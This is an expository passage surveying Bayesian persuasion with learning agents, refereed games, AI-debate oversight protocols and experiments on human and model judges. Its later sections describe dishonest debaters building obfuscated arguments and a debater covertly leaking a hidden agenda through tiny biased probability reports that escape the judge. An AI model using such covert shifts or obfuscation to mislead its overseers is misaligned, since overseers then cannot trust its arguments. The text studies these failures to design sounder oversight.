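In games with more actions, there is no general substitute for low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to $T$, then in some game an opponent earns more than the one-shot optimum by an amount that also grows in proportion to $T$. Even low swap regret doesn't protect receivers who have private information, such as bidders who know what an item is worth to them. Lin and Chen cite examples in which the other side earns much more than $V^*$ from such a learner.

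The number of signals also matters. The guarantee of $n\sqrt{KT}$ is useful only if $T$ is much larger than $n^2K$, which is easy to achieve with two colours but impractical with 100-bit strings. Liu's sampling method also fails with such strings, because the same string almost never appears twice.

### Receivers who count

The simplest learner records how often each state followed each signal and best responds to those frequencies as if they were the true posterior. A sender who can change the scheme can exploit this even when there are only two actions. In an example from Chen and Lin, the receiver tries to guess which of two equally likely states occurred, and the sender gets 1 for each wrong guess. With a rational receiver, the sender gets 1/2 per round.

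The sender reserves one signal and sends it alternately in the first state and the second, using another signal while waiting for the next state in the sequence. Half the time the reserved signal appears, the receiver's record is tied and the guess is random. The rest of the time the first state is one ahead, so the receiver guesses it, but the second state has occurred. The receiver is therefore wrong three quarters of the time after this signal. The reserved signal appears in half of all rounds, and the other signal still gives the sender about 1/2, so the sender's average is 5/8. This receiver is not a no-regret learner, because guessing the same state every time would have done better. Algorithms with low regret have to randomise, so the sender cannot exploit them this way.

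Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a counting receiver whose sender commits to one scheme but cannot explain it. The danger here is that the receiver misjudges an honest scheme. They bound the sender's loss in round $k$, compared with a receiver who knows the scheme, by

$$\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{p_s}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_s}{d_s},\qquad \nu_s=\sqrt{\sum_\omega \mu_s(\omega)\bigl(1-\mu_s(\omega)\bigr)},$$

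when the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Here $p_s$ is the probability of signal $s$, $\nu_s$ measures how uncertain the signal leaves the state, and $d_s$ is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would change action.

The prosecutor's standard scheme puts the posterior after $g$ on such a point, so $d_g=0$ and the bound is useless. Guilt and innocence are equally likely after $g$, so the judge's record shows a majority of innocent defendants about half the time, and the conviction rate is only a little over 30 percent however many cases the judge has seen. If the prosecutor instead returns $g$ for 2/7 of innocent defendants, the probability of guilt after $g$ is 60 percent. After 100 cases, the judge's record has about a 93 percent chance of supporting conviction, and the conviction rate is about 47 percent. With more cases it approaches 50 percent.

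Counting takes longer when there are many signals. Probine and colleagues construct problems with $n$ states in which the best scheme uses $n$ equally likely signals, each with a posterior on the edge of the region where the receiver does what the sender wants. The receiver has to learn a separate distribution for each signal but sees that signal in only one round out of $n$ on average. Probine and colleagues show that persuasion can need more rounds than comparable games without signals, where the receiver has only one distribution to learn.

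Computing the best scheme for a counting receiver exactly requires considering an exponential number of possible records, so Probine and colleagues use approximate methods. Adjusting the scheme by trial and error on simulated receivers worked best when there were few rounds to learn from. Designing the scheme for a receiver who makes random mistakes was a workable alternative. In a test case about safety alerts, the trial-and-error method produced schemes that used fewer signals and made it clearer to citizens what they should do.

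### Learning without a common prior

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, drop the assumption used so far that the state comes from a fixed distribution. In their example, a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator approves or rejects the drug after seeing the result. Both sides later find out whether the drug was good, but the sequence of good and bad drugs can be arbitrary. The regulator knows the design of each trial, which is the signalling scheme, so it only has to learn about the drugs.

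The company wants to do almost as well as it would have done with the best single trial design in hindsight. This is hard because a different design could have changed how the regulator behaved later. No strategy can guarantee this result if the regulator might respond to one early mistake by rejecting every drug from then on.

Assuming that the regulator has low regret, or even low swap regret, doesn't solve the problem. A regulator with inside information about the drugs can meet these standards while using that information only when it likes the company's choice of trial, because even this partial use lets it beat every simple rule. Camara and colleagues instead assume low counterfactual internal regret (CIR), which requires the regulator to make full use of any information that its behaviour under other trial designs would reveal.

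The company then forecasts the quality of the next drug from past drugs and treats the forecast as if it were a shared prior. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of drugs are good when the forecast is 30 percent. The company also leaves a margin $\varepsilon$ for a regulator who only nearly best responds. If the regulator has no private information and there are $N$ states, the company's average shortfall is at most

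$$O(\varepsilon)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(O(\text{CIR})+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\delta^{1-N}N}{T^{1/4}}\right)+O\bigl(\sqrt{\delta}\bigr)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the spacing between possible forecasts and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms.

Even with a CIR of zero, two states and the best choices of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this bound falls only as $T^{-1/24}$, so halving it takes about 17 million times as many drugs. With ten states the exponent is $-1/152$. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) points out that the method is reasonable only for very small numbers of states, and gives a replacement that avoids the exponential dependence on that number. The replacement's forecasts only have to be right on average in a limited set of situations that affect the decisions, rather than fully calibrated.

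### When the sender has to learn

A sender may also know little about the receivers. The sender's own regret is then how much less the sender earned than the best scheme would have earned over the same rounds. This regret can stay high because there are too few rounds to learn what the sender needs to know, or because the sender has enough data but cannot compute a good scheme from it.

Castiglioni, Celli, Marchesi and Gatti posed the best-known version of this problem in 2020. A new receiver arrives in each round. Each receiver's type comes from a known list, and the types can come in any order. If the sender learns each receiver's type afterwards, it can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. Bernasconi and co-authors proved in 2023 that the same rate is possible when the sender sees only the receiver's action. The best earlier bound for that case was $T^{4/5}$. Over 10,000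 rounds, ignoring constants, the improvement reduces the average loss from about 16 percent to 1 percent. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate by more than logarithmic factors.

The main obstacle is therefore computation rather than data. If a fast algorithm existed for the repeated game, a sender in the one-shot game who knew how likely each type was could draw types at random and run the algorithm on them for many simulated rounds. The sender could then use one of the resulting schemes, which would be nearly optimal on average. But guaranteeing any constant fraction of the one-shot optimum is NP-hard when the receiver's type is unknown. The sender in the repeated game therefore can't guarantee even a constant fraction of the best payoff in hindsight with polynomial work per round, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Asking receivers to report their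 types removes this obstacle, as it did in the one-shot game, and Bernasconi and co-authors then achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate with polynomial work per round.

The contrast is sharper with several receivers who each choose whether to adopt a product. With known types and private messages, the best scheme is easy to find if only the number of adopters matters (an anonymous objective) or if the returns to extra adopters never diminish (a supermodular one). Castiglioni and co-authors proved in 2021, under a similar assumption, that when the types are unknown, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best payoff in hindsight for either kind of objective. If extra adopters bring diminishing returns, a fast algorithm can get the usual fraction, $1-1/e$.

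A prior that the sender doesn't know is much less of a problem if the receiver knows it and best responds. The sender learns from each response which side of a threshold the receiver's belief is on, and so can search for the prior instead of estimating it from random states. In *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, Li and Lin achieve regret of order $\log T$ in general and $\log\log T$ when the receiver has two actions. Pan and colleagues also found $\log\log T$ regret for a judge who under-reacts to evidence.

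A sender who knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs has far more to learn. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) gives an algorithm whose regret still grows as $\sqrt T$, but with a factor that can be exponential in the size of the problem. Its lower bounds show that some exponential dependence is unavoidable. This obstacle is statistical, so more computing power would not make up for having too few rounds.

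Bollini and co-authors showed in 2026 that a player who commits to a strategy in each round, and sees only the actions of opponents of unknown types, cannot in general achieve low regret, no matter how much data the player collects. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, from July 2026, explains why this result need not carry over to persuasion. Its example is a shop whose customers also read an independent review site. The shop never sees the reviews, but it knows the quality of each product. Because the reviews also depend on quality, the shop can learn something about what customers read by comparing purchases of good and bad products.

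The problem is difficult because different reviews lead to different decisions. With ten possible reviews and ten levels of quality, the shop's signals could fall into as many as ten billion regions, each with its own pattern of responses. But only ten boundaries separate these regions, one for each review. The algorithm picks a line of beliefs that runs from "don't buy" to "buy" and measures how often customers buy at different points along it. The purchase rate jumps where the line crosses a boundary, and the size of the jump at each level of quality gives the probability of that review at that level. The algorithm finds the jumps by binary search, so the number of rounds it needs is polynomial in the number of states and reviews.

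Learning to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ rounds, and the sender then loses about $\epsilon$ in each later round. The total loss over $T$ rounds, about $1/\epsilon^3+\epsilon T$, is smallest when $\epsilon$ is about $T^{-1/4}$, which gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Nobody knows whether a better rate is possible.

Once the shop has learned all this, it still has to find the best scheme, the step that takes exponential time. With ten reviews and ten levels of quality, the algorithm's upper bound for this step is about $2^{100}$ operations, far too many to run. A proof that the corresponding problem is NP-hard applies only to receivers with many actions. Whether a fast algorithm exists for customers who either buy or don't buy is an open question.

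## The polynomial-time referee between competing provers

Most of the receivers discussed so far depend on a single sender. In a refereed game, a polynomial-time referee hears from two provers with far more computing power, who argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. All three know the input, such as a logical formula or a board game position.

Gutoski and Wu (2010), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, give the formal requirement. In its usual version, for every input, the prover arguing for the right answer, whether yes or no, must have a strategy that makes the referee give that answer with probability at least 2/3, whatever the other prover does. Playing the game enough times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as small as desired.

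### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose a computation starts with the number 1 and then, 1,024 times, triples the number and keeps only the last three digits. Alice says the final number is 962, and Bob says she is wrong. The referee asks Alice for her number after 512 steps. She says 441 and Bob accepts it, so the mistake must lie in the second half. The referee then asks for the number after 768 steps, which Bob disputes, and so on:

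| Step | Alice's number | Correct number | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 962 | 481 | 0 to 1,024 |
| 512 | 441 | 441 | 512 to 1,024 |
| 768 | 522 | 761 | 512 to 768 |
| 640 | 801 | 801 | 640 to 768 |
| 704 | 162 | 081 | 640 to 704 |
| 672 | 641 | 641 | 672 to 704 |
| 688 | 161 | 161 | 688 to 704 |
| 696 | 321 | 321 | 696 to 704 |
| 700 | 002 | 001 | 696 to 700 |
| 698 | 889 | 889 | 698 to 700 |
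| 699 | 667 | 667 | 699 to 700 |

After ten questions, one step remains. Both sides agree the number after 699 steps is 667, and Alice says the next one is 002. The referee triples 667, gets 2,001, and rules against her.

Alice can't avoid being caught by choosing different lies. The disputed range always starts with a correct number and ends with a false one, so whatever she says about the midpoint, one of the two halves also starts with a correct number and ends with a false one. If her original answer is correct, she can give correct numbers throughout, and the last step will pass the referee's check whichever halves Bob chooses.

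The method works for any computation whose individual steps are easy to check. The number of questions grows slowly with the number of steps, reaching only 100 for $2^{100}$ steps. But Bob has to know the correct number at every midpoint, which is easy for a computation of 1,024 steps but infeasible for one of $2^{100}$ unless Bob has enormous computing power.

### What a referee can decide

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that in games like this one, where everybody hears everything and the number of rounds is polynomial, the referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which need only a polynomial amount of memory. In one direction, a computation with 100 bits of memory can pass through at most $2^{100}$ states before it repeats itself, so 100 questions are enough with halving. In the other direction, a computer can work out who wins the debate by exploring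 every possible line of argument, remembering only one line at a time.

The referee can decide more problems if it questions the provers privately. Each prover then has to act without knowing what the other has said, and may need to randomise, as in poker. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the results, including two by Feige and Kilian from 1997. With polynomially many private rounds, the referee can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It can't decide any others, because these games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which is exponential. Since EXP is provably larger than P, the provers let the referee decide problems it could not decide alone.

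| Form of the game | What the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of public statements | One level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many public statements | PSPACE |
| One private message from each prover | $S_2^p$ |
| One private question to each prover, and the answers | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private rounds | EXP |
| The same, with a yes-prover who forgets earlier rounds | NEXP |

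The polynomial hierarchy consists of questions such as "is there an $x$ for which no $y$ is a good reply?", with a fixed number of turns. The class $S_2^p$ in the third row is also fairly small. According to *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020), a fast randomised algorithm could solve everything in it if it could get instant answers to NP questions. Feige and Kilian's other result was that letting the referee first ask each prover one private question raises this to PSPACE, the same power as a long public debate. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists the referee's exact power as an open question for any fixed number of private messages per prover from three upwards.

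NEXP, in the last row, is the exponential-time version of NP. A prover who forgets is more useful to the referee because a lying prover can't keep its answers consistent without remembering what it said earlier.

### From referees to AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using such games to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

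Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place might include beaches, weather and prices, but the judge hears only one line of argument, the one that each side thinks the other can't answer. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Like halving, this keeps debates short because the judge follows only one path through a huge tree.

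If a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge, the game is the public debate of Chandra and colleagues, so perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Their proposal rests on the empirical claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### The referee and the Bayesian receiver

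| | Bayesian receiver | Referee |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits first | The sender, to a signalling scheme | The referee, to a procedure |
| Prior | Shared by both sides | None |
| What the listener lacks | Facts about the state | Computing time |
| Guarantee | Best expected payoff given the signal | Right answer on every input, with high probability |
| How the verdict follows | Bayes' rule, then a best response | A fixed public check |
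| Role of competition | Optional | One prover exposes the other's lies |

The order of commitment makes a large difference. If the judge in the prosecutor's example could commit first to convicting only on conclusive proof, the prosecutor would do best to investigate fully, and the share of correct verdicts would rise from 70 to 100 percent. A Bayesian judge can't make this commitment, because after seeing the signal the judge takes whichever action then looks best.

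A referee's guarantee is also stricter, because it must hold in every case rather than on average. Always acquitting is right for 70 percent of defendants, but it would be worthless as a referee's procedure because it is wrong about every guilty one.

But the referee's problem is easier in one respect, because the input already determines the right answer. A referee with unlimited time could work it out and ignore both provers, whereas the judge could think forever without learning whether the defendant is guilty. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate, which can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

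Competing experts can let a limited receiver learn the result of a calculation it cannot do itself. Liu's investor could not interpret a rating because that meant deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula. Suppose two experts can count the satisfying assignments, and one states the total. The referee asks this expert to split the total into two counts, one for assignments that make the first variable true and one for those that make it false. If the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong, and the other expert points to it. The referee then asks for that count to be split by the next variable, and so on. With 100 variables, 100 such questions lead to a single assignment, which the referee can check. Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers.

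In a refereed game, the honest prover wins against every strategy the other prover might use. Competition between senders in a persuasion game offers no such guarantee, because even if full disclosure is an equilibrium, the senders could settle on another one.

### Whether the second prover is necessary

A public debate can do without the second prover. Feigenbaum describes proofs from around 1990 that a referee can decide everything in PSPACE by putting random questions to a single prover. These proofs translate the exact code of the computation into algebra, and nobody has the code for human judgement. The method therefore fails if some steps consist of asking a person and the referee can learn the answers only by asking.

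Suppose a conclusion depends on whether 1,000 human judgements include an odd number of yeses. A lone prover can lie about one of them, and the referee would have to check all 1,000 to be sure of catching the lie. If a second prover points to the lie, the referee has to check only that judgement.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, would still prefer to use only one prover. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which has a reason to be truthful. Their alternative works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it changes only if more than a certain fraction of the judgements change. If that fraction is 10 percent, a prover with a false conclusion must lie about more than 10 percent of the judgements, and 44 random checks would catch at least one lie 99 percent of the time. The prover must not be able to change the list of judgements once the checks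 begin, and most of the technical work is to ensure this when later questions depend on earlier answers. A second version, for judgements that follow a simple algebraic formula, suits a database better than a person.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The classical theorems assume that both provers have unlimited computing power, but AI systems don't. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a failure that can result, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long, flawed argument, and the honest debater can be sure it contains a flaw without being able to find it.

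The standard example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime anyway, arguing that no number in the lower half of the possible range divides it, and that none in the upper half does either. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and no known method finds a factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. He would have to guess correctly at each of the argument's roughly 1,000 halvings.

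Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, and she doesn't need to. In this example, the referee could ignore the debate and run the fast test. But the example represents questions for which the referee has no such test and can't tell a false argument of this kind from a true one that Bob has failed to refute. This contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Writing out the whole argument

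Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by limiting what Alice may argue. She must write out every step, and a person must be able to check each one. Bob reads the whole argument and names a faulty step, and the referee checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more time than it takes to carry out the argument once, and wins even if a dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so for a long legal contract, a person might need to read only a few sentences.

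The method covers only conclusions that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. Alice can't argue that a number is prime by saying that a huge range contains no factors, because she would have to go through the range. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

People don't always agree, so the main theorem lets each human judgement be random. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out a study and states that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, the referee polls raters, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to three quarters. When the argument needs a random choice, Alice and Bob each supply a random number and the protocol combines them, so neither can redraw until the result suits them, as the prosecutor did by repeating investigations.

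This version needs the conclusion to depend smoothly on the judgements. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must shift by at most $K$ points. The number of human judgements is then proportional to $K^2$, however long the argument is. But the constant is so large that, with $K=1$, the published protocol has the referee collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't try to make this number small, and a more careful analysis might reduce it greatly.

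For definite answers, the referee has much less to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count every bit the referee reads in the input or the debate. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit of 999,999 two-input gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The referee reads the 20 bits Bob uses to identify the gate, Alice's value for the gate, and the gate's two inputs, 23 bits in all. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the referee reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits.

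The same trick shortens any polynomial-time referee's work, because Alice can write out the referee's calculation and Bob can look for a mistake in it. A number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE with an input of $n$ bits. If we allow a short hint that depends only on the input's length, these are also the only problems for which so few bits are enough.

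The referee can't do much better. If a referee reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ positions it could ever read. So if every bit of the input matters, $\ell$ must be at least $\log_2 n$, and flipping coins saves at most about three bits. This is consistent with a result in Feigenbaum's survey, where a referee who flips coins reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, because that count excludes the input, which the referee may read in full.

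The result about logarithmic reading assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

### Estimates in place of refutations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Alice break a claim into parts without writing out the whole argument. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice must pick a part where his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that part, and a human judges the last claim they reach.

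In the earlier example of the 600-digit number, suppose the possible factors are divided into ten ranges. Bob says the number is certainly not prime and each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice wants to point to a range where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is. If she picks a range at random, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's 90 percent was only 10 points too low. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, his error is about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing.

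Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. Their method uses Alice's own abilities to find and correct Bob's errors, so computational indistinguishability helps the honest side. The method takes a lot of computation because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false parts. The bound on his work contains a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, about ten billion for ten parts, so the argument must divide into only a few parts at a time.

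Bob could abuse this freedom by assigning low probabilities to parts of a correct argument. To protect an honest Alice, the protocol requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each part's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\,\varepsilon$, for some moderate $\rho$. The stakes also grow by a factor of $\rho$ in each round. Bob can lie early on, but his lies are eventually checked against human judgement, and Alice then wins back more than she has lost. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

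Stability protects Alice only when her claim is true. If it is false, she loses on average whether or not her argument is stable. She also loses with a true claim if she can't find a stable argument for it or can't answer the questions her argument raises.

In a debate with $d$ levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which can be very small. For $\rho=4$ and $d=5$ it is 1/4,096, and Bob's errors must be even smaller than that to make lying unprofitable. The bound on his work grows with the inverse square of his error, which contributes a further factor of more than 16 million.

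The guarantee is also weaker than a referee's in two ways. It holds on average over questions, as in persuasion, and it makes Alice the leader in the sense that Bob's best estimates depend on how she plays. A Bob trained against one Alice might do badly against another.

### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice divides her claim into parts and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he chooses one part at random, and the debate continues with it.

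Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers are sound and support a certain method, and she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so Bob would find a false one by checking a random paper among the 66 with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. If she says that only 50 papers support the method, a single false answer would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol rejects this second argument as too sensitive, even if it is correct.

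To measure sensitivity in general, give each part $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and solve

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every set } B \text{ of answers whose reversal changes the conclusion.}$$

Query-complexity theorists call $\rho$ the fractional block sensitivity. In the first case, each of the 66 papers gets weight 1/17 and $\rho$ is about 3.9. In the second case, each of the 50 papers gets weight 1 and $\rho$ is 50. Bob picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false answers form one of the sets $B$, so he finds a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

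With $d$ levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. If each of three levels resembles the 66 papers, about 270 runs are enough to catch a lie with 99 percent probability. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 270 judgements, while checking everything would take 970,299.

Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each question individually. The factoring argument still can't succeed without a lot of computation. "None of these ten ranges contains a factor" has a sensitivity of 10, since one false answer overturns it, and at that sensitivity Bob's sampling is no better than searching every range.

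Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if it learns about human judgement only by asking. Bob and the referee together need on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. Doing much better would require knowing something about how people judge, such as the algebraic formula that Chen and colleagues assume.

### Correct verdicts with a hidden purpose

All of these protocols aim at a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often reach that verdict in several ways, and can choose among them for other reasons. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater who wants people to blame the maintenance company can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence that points to neglect. The listener is a referee on the question of safety, but is back in a persuasion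 game on the question of blame, with a sender who picks what to reveal and no opponent who has a reason to object.

Holland and colleagues show how this works in the doubly-efficient protocol with random judgements. Alice must report a probability at every step, and the protocol allows small errors because nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly. She can therefore raise every report slightly if a hidden fact is true and lower it slightly if it is false. With $K=1$, a shift of less than 1/2,400 has almost no effect on her chance of winning. The leaked information grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a shift this small needs millions of steps to reveal a substantial part of the secret.

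Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over a window of recent reports. Honest errors tend to cancel out in this average, which exposes a deliberate shift. With a window of 10,000 reports, the check detects a steady shift of about 1/15,000. The referee must do more work to check the window, and Alice could still leak the secret without a steady shift.

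## Human and machine judges with limited ability

AI debate protocols need a judge who gets the last step right, and persuasion theory needs a receiver who applies Bayes' rule. Experiments can test how close real judges come to meeting either requirement. Economists have mostly used small games in which every probability is known, while AI researchers have used long texts and hard problems for which nobody can specify the probabilities.

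### The prosecutor's game in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) tested a game similar to the prosecutor's game on 384 students at New York University. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver guesses its colour and earns \$2 for a correct guess. The sender earns \$2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender does best by sending the message "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. After that message the two colours are equally likely, so a Bayesian receiver who breaks ties in the sender's favour guesses red every time the message is "red", which is two thirds of the time overall.

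The experiment varied how firmly senders were committed to their schemes. Senders first chose a scheme in public. After learning the colour, they could secretly revise the scheme, but the computer had a 20, 80 or 100 percent chance of ignoring the revision, and both sides knew this probability. In half of the treatments senders could send any message, while in the rest they could either name the true colour or send a neutral message. Everyone played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

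In theory, commitment has opposite effects under these two rules. If senders can lie, signals carry no information without commitment and some information with it. If senders can only withhold the truth, receivers without a commitment to rely on treat the neutral message as bad news, so the truth comes out, and commitment lets the sender hide part of it. Under full commitment the rule should make no difference. Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make:

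| | 20% commitment | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Senders can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The changes go in the predicted directions but are too small, and the rule matters a great deal even under full commitment.

Many senders understood what commitment was for. In the 80 percent treatment where they could lie, their public schemes had a correlation of 0.43 and their secret revisions 0.02, so they promised some honesty and broke the promise when they could. About 46 percent of the strategies in that treatment were close to optimal. Another 30 percent sent "red" whatever the colour, even in public, where the receiver could see that the message meant nothing. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness,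 because the sender behaves as if no promise could bind. When senders can only withhold information, the same mistake leads them to reveal everything, which explains much of the gap between the two rules.

### What the receivers did

A Bayesian receiver should guess red whenever red is at least as likely as blue. In a simpler version of the experiment with two messages and full commitment, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when its probability was above one half, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They responded to evidence, but far less sharply than the theory assumes.

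Receivers also responded to the wording of the message, which a perfect Bayesian would ignore. When the correct probability of red was at least one half, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent of the time if it was "blue". Some receivers occasionally guessed blue even when the message proved that the ball was red.

Individual receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. For 89 percent of them, more than 80 percent of guesses fit a simple rule of guessing red when its probability exceeded a threshold, which varied from person to person. This resembles a judge whose reluctance to convict is unknown to the prosecutor. Receivers also took commitment into account. Under full commitment, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often when the public scheme made red the more likely colour. When the computer would probably use the secret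 revision, the difference was only 6 points.

A sender facing these receivers should reveal more than the textbook scheme does. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that the best reply to the receivers' behaviour has a correlation of 0.60 when senders can lie. This means sending "red" for about 37 percent of blue balls instead of 50 percent, which raises the probability of red after the message to 57 percent and leaves the same kind of slack that the prosecutor used with an erratic judge.

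### Evidence chosen from a larger pool

People have more trouble with evidence that somebody has selected. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each review is favourable with probability 70 percent if the product is good and 30 percent if it is bad. One favourable review picked at random raises the probability that the product is good to 70 percent. If the seller picks the best of ten reviews, a favourable one raises it only to 50.7 percent, because even a bad product almost always gets at least one favourable review in ten.

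In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning. The sender saw $N$ pieces of evidence and could show at most $K$ of them, where $K$ was 1 or 3 and $N$ was $K$, 10 or 50. Receivers knew both numbers. They became more sceptical as $N$ grew, but not by enough. Their guesses were reasonably good when the evidence was not selected. When the sender had hidden or selected some of it, their guesses were too optimistic, by similar amounts in the two cases. Selection misled receivers more overall because senders selected evidence much more often than they hid it outright.

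Because receivers knew $N$ and $K$, their optimism can't have come from a false belief about how much evidence the sender had. Farina and colleagues find that a model with a simple form of naivety accounts for the pattern. They also find that a minority of senders would not show misleadingly good evidence when the truth was bad, which made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. A law that forces senders to show exactly $K$ items would achieve little when $N$ is large, since almost all senders already do.

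### Judges of debates

The best-known debate experiments used reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges hard questions about passages they had not read. Two human experts who had the passage argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer only half the time.

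Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with passages the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy and weaker language models 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without help. When each debater drafted several arguments and used the one that a judge model found most persuasive, the judges became more accurate, as supporters of debate had hoped.

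In these experiments the judge lacked facts, and might have answered well if given the passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added problems in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on the reading tasks, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

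This pattern is awkward for the theory of debate, in which a polynomial-time referee has the whole input and lacks only computing power. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems resemble the referee's position far more than the reading tasks do. The strongest evidence for debate therefore comes from a situation closer to persuasion with evidence, where the senders hold documents that the receiver can't see. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the honest debater can't find, are also a practical worry, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that they emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

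In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with strong views about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical, and had them assess factual claims with the help of AI advisers. Their verdicts were roughly ten percentage points more accurate with two advisers arguing opposite sides than with a single adviser. Sceptics gained too, but less than people with mainstream views.

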